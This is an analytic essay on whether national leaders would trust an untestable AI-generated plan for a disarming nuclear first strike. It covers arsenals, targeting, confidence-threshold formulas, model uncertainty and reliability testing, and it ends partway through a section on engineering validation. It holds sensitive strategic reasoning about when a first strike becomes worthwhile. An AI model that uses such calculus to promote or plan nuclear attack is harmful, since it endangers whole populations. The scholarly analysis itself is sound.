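# Whether leaders would trust an AI-planned disarming strike that cannot be tested

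## What a disarming strike is and why it cannot be rehearsed

A disarming first strike, sometimes called a "splendid first strike", is an attack meant to destroy or disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. No state has ever attempted one against a nuclear-armed opponent. The usual explanation is fear of a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by the state that was attacked. If a country can count on some of its weapons surviving any attack, and on getting an order to them, its enemy has little to gain by striking first. Deterrence between the nuclear powers has rested on that calculation since the late 1950s.

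Progress in artificial intelligence has led people to ask whether the calculation will hold. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into their conventional and nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). A planning system might eventually give a national leader a complete plan for a disarming strike and an estimate of its chance of success. The leader would have to decide how much to trust that estimate, even though nobody could have tested the plan.

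### The forces an attacker must deal with

Russia's arsenal illustrates how much a disarming strike might have to destroy. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia deploys about 1,796 strategic warheads: 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases.

Missile silos are the easiest of these targets to locate, because they are large, fixed and visible from space. They rely on concrete and fast launch for protection. Russia keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes, so an attacker's warheads have to land before the launch order gets through. A single miss can also leave Russia with several warheads to fire back, since *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists up to ten on each of the 40 oldest heavy missiles. China has put missiles into some 100 silos in new fields that hold roughly 320, according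 to Pentagon figures in the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. An attacker who cannot tell the full silos from the empty ones has to hit them all.

Russia has 198 road-mobile launchers, heavy trucks that each carry a missile. Crews hide the trucks under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and move them at night or beneath cloud. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described the hunt for them in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In most unclassified models of a disarming strike, the attacker works out roughly where a truck is and bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. A smaller search area leaves more warheads for other targets.

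Missile submarines can stay submerged for months, in water that blocks radar and distorts sound. The Russian table lists 13 of them with 208 missiles, while the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research office of the US Congress, gives round figures of 12 with 192. The two may count boats under repair differently, but even one boat matters because it could carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The table shows Russia's newer boats holding 16 missiles with six warheads each, or 96 warheads in total.

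Bombers are the slowest part of the force. On an ordinary day they are probably also the easiest to destroy before they can attack, since Russian bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons. But a few days into a crisis, they may be in the air or at other airfields.

All of a country's nuclear weapons depend on a network that warns of attack and carries launch orders, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The American network consists of perhaps 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include infrared satellites that detect missile launches, warning radars, and aircraft that serve as flying command posts or relay orders to submarines. Cutting a rival's NC3 could delay retaliation while the rest of the attack reached its targets, but it might not prevent it. British submarines carry a letter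 from the prime minister for use if the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send a retaliatory order even if the leadership was dead. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and whether it ever fully entered service.

The attacker has to reach all of this at nearly the same moment, because any weapon left for the second hour will probably have been fired already. Land-based missiles take around 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and submarine missiles fired from close by might take half that. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia's published policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way.

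Even a strike that destroyed 99 per cent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads would leave about 18, and the missile warheads have estimated yields of 100 to 800 kilotons, against roughly 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. Most academics hold that unless the attacker can be very sure of destroying everything, the number of survivors hardly matters, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. Defenders of damage limitation, the doctrine that destroying part of a rival's arsenal is worthwhile even if some weapons survive, see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. American policy has long leaned towards damage limitation. Winter-Levy calls the definition of meaningful damage limitation a political question, which seems right, because no planner, human or machine, can work out for a president how many lost cities are too many.

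### What an AI planner might contribute

AI could most obviously help find the targets. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and software could combine them with sonar and other sensor data to pick out faint traces of a mobile launcher or a submarine. AI could also schedule the strike's thousands of steps across missiles, submarines, aircraft and computer networks, and revise the schedule whenever a launcher moved. It could design cyber operations to blind the enemy's warning systems or delay its orders.

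Simulation would combine these pieces. A planner could run the attack many thousands of times against a model of the opponent, varying the weather, the equipment failures and the enemy's reactions, and count the runs in which no warhead came back. If that happened in 970 of every 1,000 runs, the system might report a 97 per cent chance of success. That figure would apply to the real attack only as far as the model resembles the real opponent.

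An assurance is a planner's statement that a plan will work, together with the evidence for it. Generals have always given assurances, but an AI system could support one with far more calculation than any staff could do, and perhaps more than any staff could check.

Experts disagree about whether AI could make a disarming strike feasible. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, thinks it unlikely against a state that has arranged its forces well, since the defender can add decoys, randomise its movements and hide weapons in new places. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, and that a country with a lead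 could build the means of attack faster than its rival could build countermeasures. Even if a particular plan could work, a leader would struggle to tell it from a flawed one, because both could come with the same estimated chance of success.

### What can be tried beforehand, and what cannot

Engineers normally settle this kind of doubt by validation, or checking a model, weapon or plan against the real conditions in which it must work. The most convincing form is an end-to-end test, a trial of the whole system from the order to the effect. Planners can validate the parts of a disarming strike extensively, but they cannot test the whole strike end to end.

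Missiles are the clearest example of a part of a disarming strike that states can test. On 12 May 2026 Russia fired its new Sarmat missile from a test silo at Plesetsk, and it reportedly hit its target at the Kura range, about 5,700 kilometres away. This was the missile's first known success since April 2022, after numerous failures. On 6 July China launched a missile, probably a JL-2, from a submarine. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes the launch as the first test of that type's maximum range. The Pentagon estimates that the Chinese navy had already replaced all its deployed JL-2s with a newer missile. Even a single component can therefore serve for years without a full test, and in both of these tests the crew chose the day and faced no enemy fire.

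Planners can also partly test the search. An AI system could predict where a Russian launcher will be tomorrow, and a satellite could check. It could also search for the attacker's own submarines, whose positions the navy knows. A leader would be right to give weight to months of such results. But planners can only score predictions about launchers they know of. A launcher that has never appeared in any image does not count as a miss, and neither does a decoy that fooled both the system and its examiners. Lalwani similarly argues that certainty about the location of every weapon would require certainty of having seen through every countermeasure. The opponent may also behave differently in a crisis than on the ordinary days when planners tested the system.

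Cyber operations are harder to test. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker cannot run its malware on the rival's actual command network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. Russia's published conditions for nuclear use include action against critical infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response, so a test that Russia discovered might start the war that the planners were preparing to win. The attacker has to build a replica instead, which can include only what spies have learned about one of the rival's best-guarded networks.

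Staff exercises and wargames let commanders practise their own side of the plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, judges that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American command enterprise in a real crisis, which leaves exercises "crucial, yet insufficient". He is writing about a system that its own operators can inspect, whereas planners of a disarming strike would need a model of an adversary's system.

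No one can rehearse all the parts together either. A full rehearsal would need the real target, with its real crews making their own decisions and noticing nothing until too late, so a rehearsal realistic enough to be informative would be an attack. The shortage of real cases affects the AI system as well as its examiners. Horowitz observes that developers of AI for early warning would have to train it on simulated data, since no large record of nuclear attacks exists. A system for planning such attacks would face the same gap. Fearon contrasts the strike with running a national air traffic system, which is also enormously complex but operates every day, so its managers learn from its faults. He cannot see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the odds that thousands of uncertain steps would all succeed together in a single attempt.

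That is a political scientist's judgement, and people have built some complicated things that worked the first time. Weapons testing has a long record of what engineers can learn about a system without ever trying it as a whole.

### Who would decide

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. It traces this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, first codified in 1948. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and the laws of armed conflict are the only legal barrier to a president doing so.

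The president can choose from prepared war plans, reportedly kept in a satchel that a military aide carries, or ask Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, to draw up another. Once personal codes confirm the president's identity, the order goes out. The procedure dates from the Cold War, when planners feared a surprise attack that might leave a president less than ten minutes to decide. In a disarming strike, the attacker chooses the timing, so a president could question the planners for weeks and ask for a second opinion. The system would still pass on the order at once. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that proposals for reform now concentrate on preventing an unwise first strike. American policy requires a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system's plan would become an attack only if a person chose to rely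 on it.

In Russia, President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to hold the three briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and one of the two officials must reportedly countersign Putin's order. Outsiders know much less about China. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, but China has not published how it would decide to use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues believe that China stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers, and that Xi's purges of senior officers make it unlikely that the military would receive them in normal times. A Chinese leader planning a disarming strike would probably have to start by handing the warheads over to the military, and many more people would then learn of the preparations.

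### Belief, action and obedience

Whether an AI system's assurance could lead to a disarming strike depends on three questions, the first of which is whether the leader would believe it. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons "with 100% certainty", and doubts that the president would simply accept it. But a leader's trust may not match the quality of the plan. Horowitz expects people to trust military AI too much in some periods and too little in others.

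A leader could believe the figure and still refuse to strike, out of horror at the killing or because the remaining few per cent might mean losing several cities. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and never used that advantage to attack it. Fearon guesses that a premeditated strike would be unlikely even if a leader became more confident that it would work. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. In such a crisis, a leader might act on an assurance that would have seemed far too weak a month earlier.

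Officers would also have to pass on the order to strike, and crews would have to launch. In the United States, they must obey legal orders from a competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to outright refusal.

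## How much confidence a strike would require

Some experts think a leader would have to be almost certain of success before attempting a disarming strike. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the attacker would need "close to 100% certainty", because the attack would leave no room for error. If so, an AI system's assurance would have to be extraordinarily reliable to affect the leader's decision.

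The confidence threshold is the lowest probability of success at which a leader would prefer striking to waiting. It depends on how much harm the leader expects from a failed strike and from not striking, so it can be close to 100 percent in calm times and much lower in a crisis.

### Why the odds would be hard to know

Fearon's case against the strike begins with the number of things that must go right. If a strike had 1,000 necessary steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of success, the whole strike would have only about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding. To raise that to 99 per cent, planners would have to make each step 99.999 per cent reliable.

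Real planners would build in spares. If one warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99 per cent chance and three have 99.9, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. Fearon accepts that an attack might succeed despite some minor equipment failures. But spares don't help against a submarine that nobody has found, or against a common-cause failure, in which one hidden fault, such as a wrong assumption about how strong the silos are, makes many warheads fail together. Automation would not make the attack much simpler. Fearon points out that replacing the people who carry out thousands of tasks would require far more hardware and software, all of which can break.

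Without a full rehearsal, planners would have to estimate the overall odds of success from simulations. Fearon thinks AI might improve the simulations, but worries that people would find it very difficult to tell whether the new forecasts were really better or "highly misleading". A plan might therefore have a 98 per cent chance of working without anyone being able to know it.

Some of Fearon's reasons apply to any planner, however intelligent. If a general chooses between lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the choice before the order goes out. A missile crew could pick its next hiding place the same way, although an AI system might still follow its truck by satellite once it moved. He also expects cyberwarfare to make commanders less confident in almost any complicated operation, because they cannot be sure the enemy has not already hacked their systems.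 An attacker who relied on an AI planner would have the same worry about the planner and its data.

These are strong reasons to distrust a precise figure such as 98.7 per cent, but weaker reasons to distrust a rough one. A leader who could estimate only that the chance of success was between 70 and 95 per cent would still know to strike if the threshold were 50 per cent and to wait if it were 99. The lack of a test therefore matters most when the threshold is high.

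In Lalwani's imagined briefing, a president is told that an AI system has found all of China's weapons. She says that a president who believed this might still not be certain enough to act on it. One good reason is that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. If an attacker knew the position of all 198 of Russia's road-mobile launchers and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 14 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would be 82 per cent.

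### Working out the threshold

A simple calculation shows how good the odds would have to be. Let a successful strike cost the leader 1, since even success would mean mass killing and worldwide condemnation. Let a failed strike, followed by nuclear retaliation, cost 100. Call the cost of waiting w. The units are arbitrary, because only the comparison between the three numbers matters. If the strike has a probability p of success, its expected cost, meaning the average of the two outcomes weighted by how likely they are, is

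p × 1 + (1 − p) × 100 = 100 − 99p.

Striking is better than waiting when this is less than w, which is the same as saying

p > (100 − w) / 99.

Waiting carries little risk in quiet times, because the rival will probably not attack tomorrow or next year. If w is 2, the threshold is 98/99, or 0.990. If a serious crisis raises w to 20, the threshold falls to 0.808. If war seems about as likely as not and w reaches 50, the threshold is 0.505, and the leader should strike on slightly better than even odds.

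The threshold drops this far because the leader weighs how much worse than waiting a failed strike would be against how much better a successful one would be. When w is 2, failure is 98 units worse than waiting and success is only 1 unit better, so the leader needs odds of success of 98 to 1. When w is 20, failure is 80 units worse and success is 19 units better, so odds of a little over 4 to 1 are enough.

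Nobody knows what these costs would be for a real president, and changing them changes the results. If failure cost 200 instead of 100, the threshold at a w of 20 would be 0.905. A leader who was horrified by the killing might put the cost of a successful strike at 10. If waiting cost only 2, that leader would refuse to strike however likely it was to succeed, and a better assurance from an AI system would change nothing. Moral objections can therefore rule out a strike in calm times, but in a crisis that raised w to 20, the same leader would strike at a probability of success above 0.889.

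Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar condition from the other direction. Tan, a finance scholar, treats waiting as free and asks how valuable victory would have to be to justify a first strike. With D for the damage from failure and I for the cost of mounting the attack, the prize has to be worth at least

(I + (1 − p) × D) / p.

If the attacker would suffer damage (D) of 100 after a failed strike and attacking has no other downside, a 90 per cent chance of success justifies a strike only for a prize worth at least about 11, and a 99 per cent chance only for a prize worth at least about 1. Doubling the damage doubles the prize required, which is the usual argument that large arsenals keep the peace.

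Tan writes mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. He argues that this race lacks the same restraint. If one side's AGI went disastrously wrong, the side that had held back would suffer just as much, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to go first. In a nuclear standoff, waiting normally keeps a country safe, but a leader who became convinced that the rival was about to attack anyway would lose that reason to wait.

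### Fear of being attacked first

Schelling (1958) examined how two sides might attack each other mainly because each feared the other would. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the American research organisation RAND, he asked whether a small initial chance of war could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side took account of the other's fears, and whether this could happen to two rational players who fully understood their situation.

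Fear of attack is dangerous because it lowers the threshold for a strike, even for a leader who wants nothing from the rival and does not dislike it. Suppose the loss from waiting is 2 if the rival does not attack and 100 if it does. If the leader sees a 10 per cent chance of attack, the average loss from waiting, w, is 11.8, and the threshold falls from 0.990 to 0.891. A chance of about 18 per cent raises w to 20 and lowers the threshold to 0.808.

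Suppose two leaders each have a plan they believe is 85 per cent likely to work. Each should wait if the chance of being attacked seems lower than about 14 per cent, and strike if it seems higher. Both know the other is making the same calculation. If a radar fault or an intercepted message leads one of them to think the other is getting nervous, both leaders' estimates can rise above 14 per cent, even though neither wanted a war.

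A better planning system would make this worse. If AI raised each leader's confidence from 85 to 95 per cent, striking would become the better choice once a leader saw just a 4 per cent chance of being attacked. Even if that confidence never came near the 99 per cent a leader would want in calm times, it could make a crisis much harder to survive.

The rival's beliefs also matter. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe a technology can do, regardless of what it can really do. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the same volume that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to become useless may feel an "imperative to strike first". An American president might privately dismiss an AI system's assurance, but if Chinese leaders heard of it and took it seriously, the president would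 still have to worry about what they might do.

Frightened states can also protect their weapons in ways that make waiting more dangerous for everyone. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) expects that some might give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. These measures would make retaliation more certain, which should raise the threshold for an attacker, but they would also make an accidental launch more likely, which increases w and lowers the threshold.

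But a crisis also makes the strike less likely to work. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a study by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, finds that an attack is most feasible "out of the blue" in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. Most other targets are also in known places then, so the hard part is finding the few submarines at sea. Once a country raises its alert level, its launchers disperse, more submarines go on patrol and its bombers stand ready to take off.

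A strike is therefore most likely to succeed when leaders require the most confidence to order it. By the time fear has lowered the required confidence to 0.8, the chance of success may have fallen below 0.8. The most dangerous period is probably early in a crisis, when one side has become afraid and the other has not yet moved its weapons. An AI system that could track launchers after they dispersed would prolong that period.

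### Doubting the planner's figure

An AI system might report a probability that clears the threshold, but a leader should not simply compare the two numbers. The reasoning or the simulation behind the reported figure might itself be wrong, a possibility known as model uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for it. They were writing about catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle-physics experiment that endangers humanity, and they point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

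P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They note that when an estimate is extremely high, doubt about the argument behind it lowers the estimate instead.

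Suppose, then, that an AI planner reports a 0.999 chance of success. The leader is 90 per cent sure that its model is sound, and thinks the strike would have even odds if it were not. The leader's own figure should be

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.949.

That is enough to strike when waiting carries a loss of 20 and the threshold is 0.808, but it is well below the 0.990 needed in calm times. The AI system could not close the gap by reporting a higher probability, since even a reported probability of 1 would raise the leader's confidence only to 0.95. To reach 0.990, the leader would have to be about 98 per cent sure of the model.

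The assumption of even odds matters a good deal. The attack might still succeed if the model is wrong about the weather, but it will almost certainly fail if the model is wrong about the number of submarines at sea. The table shows how much trust a leader would need in each case when the system reports 0.999.

| Cost of waiting | Chance of success needed | Trust needed if a wrong model means even odds | Trust needed if a wrong model means certain failure |
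|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.990 | 98% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.808 | 62% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.505 | 1% | 51% |

In calm times, a leader needs to be almost sure the model is right, regardless of the consequences if it is wrong. When war looks as likely as not, a leader might act on its plan even if the model seemed little more reliable than a coin toss.

Trust of 98 per cent is a lot to ask, because the result holds only if the theory, the model and the calculation are all free of error. Ord and colleagues distinguish these three kinds of error. In a strike plan, the theory would include how sound travels through seawater and how officers behave under attack. The model would apply that theory to a particular enemy, given its habits and the number of its submarines. The calculation would turn the model into a number. To be 98 per cent sure of the whole, a leader would have to be about 99.3 per cent sure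 of each part.

Even careful people make mistakes. A random sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11 per cent of its statistical results. Hospital staff, who know that a mistake could kill, give the wrong dose in about 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Programmers missed a fault in a standard Java search routine for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. An AI planner would probably make fewer such mistakes than people do, but even with perfect arithmetic it could still be using the wrong number of submarines.

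Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with a second, independent argument, because two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either is alone. A leader could ask two AI systems. If each had a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw and the flaws were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, and their agreement would raise the leader's confidence to 0.994, above even the calm-time threshold. But two systems that use the same satellite images and spies' reports are not independent. If there were a 5 per cent chance that an error in the shared intelligence had misled both, the leader's confidence could not rise above about 0.974.

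Even a fairly small fear of attack can be enough to make a leader skip checks on the model. Economists have long argued that uncertainty is a reason to delay irreversible decisions, and Tan adds that the fear of a rival moving first weakens that reason. For the leader at 0.949 who faces a loss of 20 from waiting, striking immediately has an expected loss of about 6. If a week's work could show for certain whether the model was sound, the expected loss would fall to about 3, because the leader would strike only if it was. The week would be worth taking unless the rival had more than about a 3 per cent chance of attacking in the meantime.

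### Accepting less than complete success

Supporters of damage limitation would judge a plan by how many cities it was likely to save, and they reject the assumption made so far that a strike either works or fails. Their standard can completely change how much confidence a strike would require.

Imagine a plan with a 50 per cent chance that no warhead comes back, a 40 per cent chance that the attacker loses two cities, and a 10 per cent chance of full retaliation. Suppose two leaders accept these probabilities and rate the harm from complete success at 1, from waiting at 20, and from full retaliation at 100. If the first leader rates the loss of two cities at 10, the expected harm from striking is 14.5, and that leader would strike. The second leader thinks losing two cities is as bad as full retaliation, which raises the expected harm to 50.5, and would wait. The first leader would strike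 with only a 50 per cent chance of complete success, far below the 80.8 per cent that the simple formula requires.

This is a serious objection to the view that an attacker needs near-certainty, but it is weaker in peacetime. When the loss from waiting is 2, both leaders should refuse to strike, since even the more tolerant one would accept a 40 per cent chance of losing two cities to escape a small and distant danger. Damage limitation makes most sense to someone who already thinks nuclear war is likely. To such a leader, a failed strike may be less terrible than being hit first, because it would still destroy some of the weapons the enemy would otherwise have used.

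Missile defence could make an imperfect strike more tolerable, and Pimpale considers it the key to the scheme. The United States has 44 interceptors of the relevant kind, and he puts each one's chance of hitting its target at 55 per cent. If a strike on Russia left 18 warheads, about 1 per cent of its deployed strategic force, firing two interceptors at each would still let three or four through on average. Firing eight at each would cut the chance of any getting through to about 3 per cent, provided that misses were independent of one another and no interceptor was diverted by a decoy. Pimpale imagines an AI-assisted industry producing thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and around 100,000 more in orbit.

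Judging by these numbers, interceptors could raise a leader's confidence more than another decimal place in the AI system's forecast would. But the defence would also be untried. Winter-Levy notes that decoys often cost much less than interceptors, and that rivals have strong reasons to hide the data an AI system would need to tell decoys from warheads. A flaw in the software that sorts them could affect every interceptor at once.

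Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. This would hardly affect the threshold of a leader who already saw little harm in a successful strike. But the horrified leader who rated that harm at 10 could go from refusing at any probability of success to considering the odds.

He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to carry out a disarming strike within two to five years of gaining that lead. He presents this as a judgement of technical feasibility only, in a scenario set in the mid-2030s. The estimate is a reason to be less confident that the true odds of success will always be poor, but it does not resolve Fearon's doubt about how anyone would know when the odds had become good.

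A leader with such a capability might not need to use it. Pimpale suggests that if the attacker showed its new forces openly, a rival that saw no hope of retaliating might give in without a fight. But the rival would have to believe that it could not retaliate, and it would have strong reasons to look for mistakes in that claim. Openness would also give the rival time to respond. Winter-Levy observes that other countries would notice new sensors throughout the ocean or a huge missile shield, but might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing images it already collected. A secret breakthrough of that kind seems the most likely way for AI to offer a leader a sudden opportunity.

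### Closing windows

Such an opportunity would pressure a leader to act before it passed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could produce "superweapons". Their examples include sensors that make the ocean transparent, a system that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that stops all retaliation. Any of these might give one state a "strategic monopoly", and they expect that even trying to gain such a monopoly would tempt rivals to act while they still could.

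In the formula, the prospect of permanent weakness increases the loss from waiting. A state that is ahead might fear losing its advantage, and Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country that alone had AGI could be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. A state that is behind has more to fear but is less likely to have a workable plan for a disarming strike. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect threatened states to consider sabotage or attacks on the data centres where a rival trains its AI.

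*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how quickly such fears might grow. In its scenario, AI has made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the science has advanced by a century, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines has made its first deployment. A government that foresaw this would expect its safest weapons to become vulnerable within a decade. The paper also draws on interviews with senior national security officials and experts, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would develop.

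That uncertainty may hold leaders back. Winter-Levy points out that states know what nuclear war looks like, whereas nobody knows whether living with a rival that had won the race to AGI would be so terrible. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for considering preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States planned to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither led to an attack. These cases show that intelligent people can consider preventive war when they have limited time to act, but not that they will start one.

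Analysts also disagree about whether AI would make a disarming strike possible at all. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts Hendrycks and colleagues with the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help the side hiding its weapons more than the side looking for them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position. It accepts that a state with a large technological lead might be able to carry out a disarming strike, but doubts that any state could be certain enough to justify the risk. It expects this uncertainty to delay an American attack on China in particular, giving China time to improve its forces, which would create more uncertainty and delay.

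### Rulers who might need less certainty

The costs in the formula are the leader's own and may differ from the population's. A ruler with a deep bunker and little concern for the people outside it might put the cost of failure at 40 instead of 100. In a crisis with a waiting cost of 20, that would lower the threshold from 0.808 to 0.513. In calm times the ruler's threshold would still be 0.974, because a strike offers so little gain that callousness alone does not make it attractive.

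Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to absorb losses. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author similarly argues that governments protect their citizens partly because they need workers and soldiers. If machines replaced them, rulers who were safe themselves would have less reason to avoid risks to everyone else. The author expects this to lead to reckless bargaining more than to deliberate attempts to win a nuclear war.

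Neither writer gives evidence that autocrats have accepted higher nuclear risks. A dictator could have as much to lose from a failed strike as an elected president, though for more selfish reasons. A dictator's first concern is often personal survival. Retaliation might be aimed at the leadership, and a ruler who had lost several cities might soon lose power.

A ruler who expected to lose power anyway would be more dangerous, because he would lose by waiting too. If failure meant a loss of 40 and waiting a loss of 30, the threshold would be only 0.256. Fearon thinks that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, plausibly cares more about keeping power than his opponents care about removing him, and might launch missiles if he thought he was losing it. But Kim could not hope to disarm the United States. Pimpale considers only the United States and China capable of attempting an AI-enabled strike,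 so the behavior of an American or Chinese leader facing defeat or removal from office matters most.

### Do leaders need certainty?

Under the formula, leaders need 100 per cent certainty only when waiting is no worse than a successful strike. Winter-Levy claims only that they need to be close to certain, which does follow if waiting does little harm, as has been the case for most of the nuclear age. His view therefore looks right for peacetime, but extending it to every situation a president might face would require evidence about how leaders behave.

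The most familiar evidence is American restraint in the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy says American leaders held back because they expected the public to reject a surprise attack, and did not want to start another war or appear as the aggressor. These objections to the strike itself would have applied even if success had been certain, so the case is weak evidence of how leaders would treat a 95 per cent chance of success in a crisis.

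AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders are too confident in themselves to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. That seems plausible, but it applies only when the leader and the machine disagree. A leader who already wanted to strike, but had been held back by generals' warnings that the strike would fail, might welcome a system that put the chance of success at 97 per cent.

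A refusal would also be hard to interpret. If a president turned down a plan with a reported 97 per cent chance of success, the formula would imply that the harm from waiting was less than about 4. But the president might not have believed the 97 per cent, or might have found the killing unacceptable. People also often treat a small risk very differently from no risk, which a calculation based on average harm leaves out. The formula can be used to work out what a leader with given fears and values ought to do, but predicting a real leader's decision would require knowing that leader's fears and values.

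## What engineers can know about a system never tried as a whole

In calm times, a leader would have to be about 98 per cent sure that the model behind an AI system's plan was sound. Engineers have argued for decades about how to justify that much confidence, because they often have to vouch for systems they cannot fully test, such as airliner software, nuclear missiles and warheads. They can calculate fairly precisely how much a given number of tests proves, and they know from some expensive failures what tests tend to miss.

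### How many trials it takes

Suppose an engineer tests a device n times and it never fails. If R is the chance that it works on each occasion, the chance of a perfect record is R multiplied by itself n times. The engineer picks n large enough that a device no better than R would probably have failed at least once. Jose (2023), a writer on quality control, gives the rule as

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

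where C is the desired confidence and ln is the natural logarithm. To be 95 per cent confident that a device works at least 99.9 per cent of the time, the engineer needs 2,995 independent trials without a failure. The documentation of reliability, a statistics package for programmers, has the same figure. One failure along the way pushes the number up to about 4,740.

A strike might not need to be that reliable. Showing 99 per cent reliability, which is close to a leader's threshold in calm times, takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing 95 per cent takes 59. An arms programme could test a valve or a radio that many times, but it cannot hold even one trial of a disarming strike.

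Without trials, the obvious basis for confidence is a good track record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers how far to trust a new program because the method behind it has always worked before. An observer who has seen n successes in n attempts, and has no other information, should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2). One success gives a probability of two-thirds, and reaching 0.99 takes 98 successes in a row.

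An AI planner might well build up such a record in air campaigns and raids. But the formula assumes that the next job is the same kind as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are. It is hard to see why 98 successful raids would count as 98 small disarming strikes. A general would also know other things, such as how often missiles fly properly, and could reasonably start above even odds. Still, anyone who ends up very confident after little testing must have been nearly that confident at the start, and should be able to explain why.

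Civil aviation has faced a more extreme version of this problem. Regulators may want flight software to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that one copy of such software would have to run for about 1.1 million years before engineers could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, this would still take 114 years.

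Regulators have let such aircraft fly anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes a senior official at the British Civil Aviation Authority who conceded that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. This is a weak precedent for trusting an untested strike, because evidence about an airliner keeps accumulating after its approval. The aircraft flies every day, mostly in ordinary weather with two pilots watching, and the authorities can ground the fleet if something looks wrong.

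### From the parts to the whole

Planners can test many parts of a strike hundreds of times, so what they can know about the whole strike depends largely on how well those results carry over to it. Small risks add up even in a strike of only 300 independent tasks. If each task has a 0.999 chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.74.

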